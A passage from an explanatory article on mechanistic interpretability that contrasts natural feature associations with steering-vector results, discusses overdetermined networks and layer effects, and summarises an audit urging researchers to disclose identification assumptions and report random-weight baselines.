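The natural result in this table is a within-block association or a comparison of near-identical prompts. The steering result comes from an edit within the feature's normal range.

| Natural result | Steering result | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Effect of similar size | The feature affects the outcome, or the vector also moves a related feature that does | Steer the related features separately, then repeat both estimates on new prompts |
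| Association | Little or no effect | The feature records the text or shares a cause with the outcome; a backup route compensates; the edit is at the wrong layer or position | Keep the text fixed and edit other layers, then several related features together |
| No association | Effect | The feature barely varies in ordinary runs; another feature cancels its effect; the edit activates a hidden pathway | Check the feature's range, patch in values from real runs, and look for prompts where it varies more |
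| No association | Little or no effect | The feature doesn't matter here, or the tests are too small or use a poor measure of it | Check the confidence intervals, then repeat with a feature known to affect the outcome |

An effect with the wrong sign, or one several times larger or smaller than predicted, should count as a disagreement even if both results are statistically significant.

The second row is the hardest to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as often overdetermined, meaning that several routes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Blocking one route may then leave the behaviour unchanged, even though the model was using that route. The result can also depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), some concepts were present in earlier layers' activations, but steering worked only in later layers,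 where the concept's direction lined up with the model's output.

In the third row, the size of the edit is the first thing to check, because the effect may appear only when the edit pushes the feature well beyond its natural range.

### What researchers should disclose

Both kinds of estimate depend on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data reveal a causal effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section listing these assumptions. Six discussed some of them. Five based causal claims on a measure such as the effect of removing a component, without explaining what else had to be true for the claims to hold.

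Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. They then had two people classify 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section. But those two worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audit shows that the omission occurs in several prominent papers but doesn't show how common it is.

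Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a comparison between natural variation and steering, a useful report would include:

- the feature's definition, layer and positions, and whether the researchers chose it using the same runs
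- the number of blocks and continuations, and how the researchers labelled outcomes
- the feature's range in unedited runs and the values they set it to
- how far the edited activations were from natural ones, and what random directions of the same size did
- both estimates in the same units, with confidence intervals
- the routes from the text to the outcome that they assumed away, and what result would have counted against their conclusion

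*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to social scenes. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Researchers should therefore report how much better their probe does on the trained model than on a random one.
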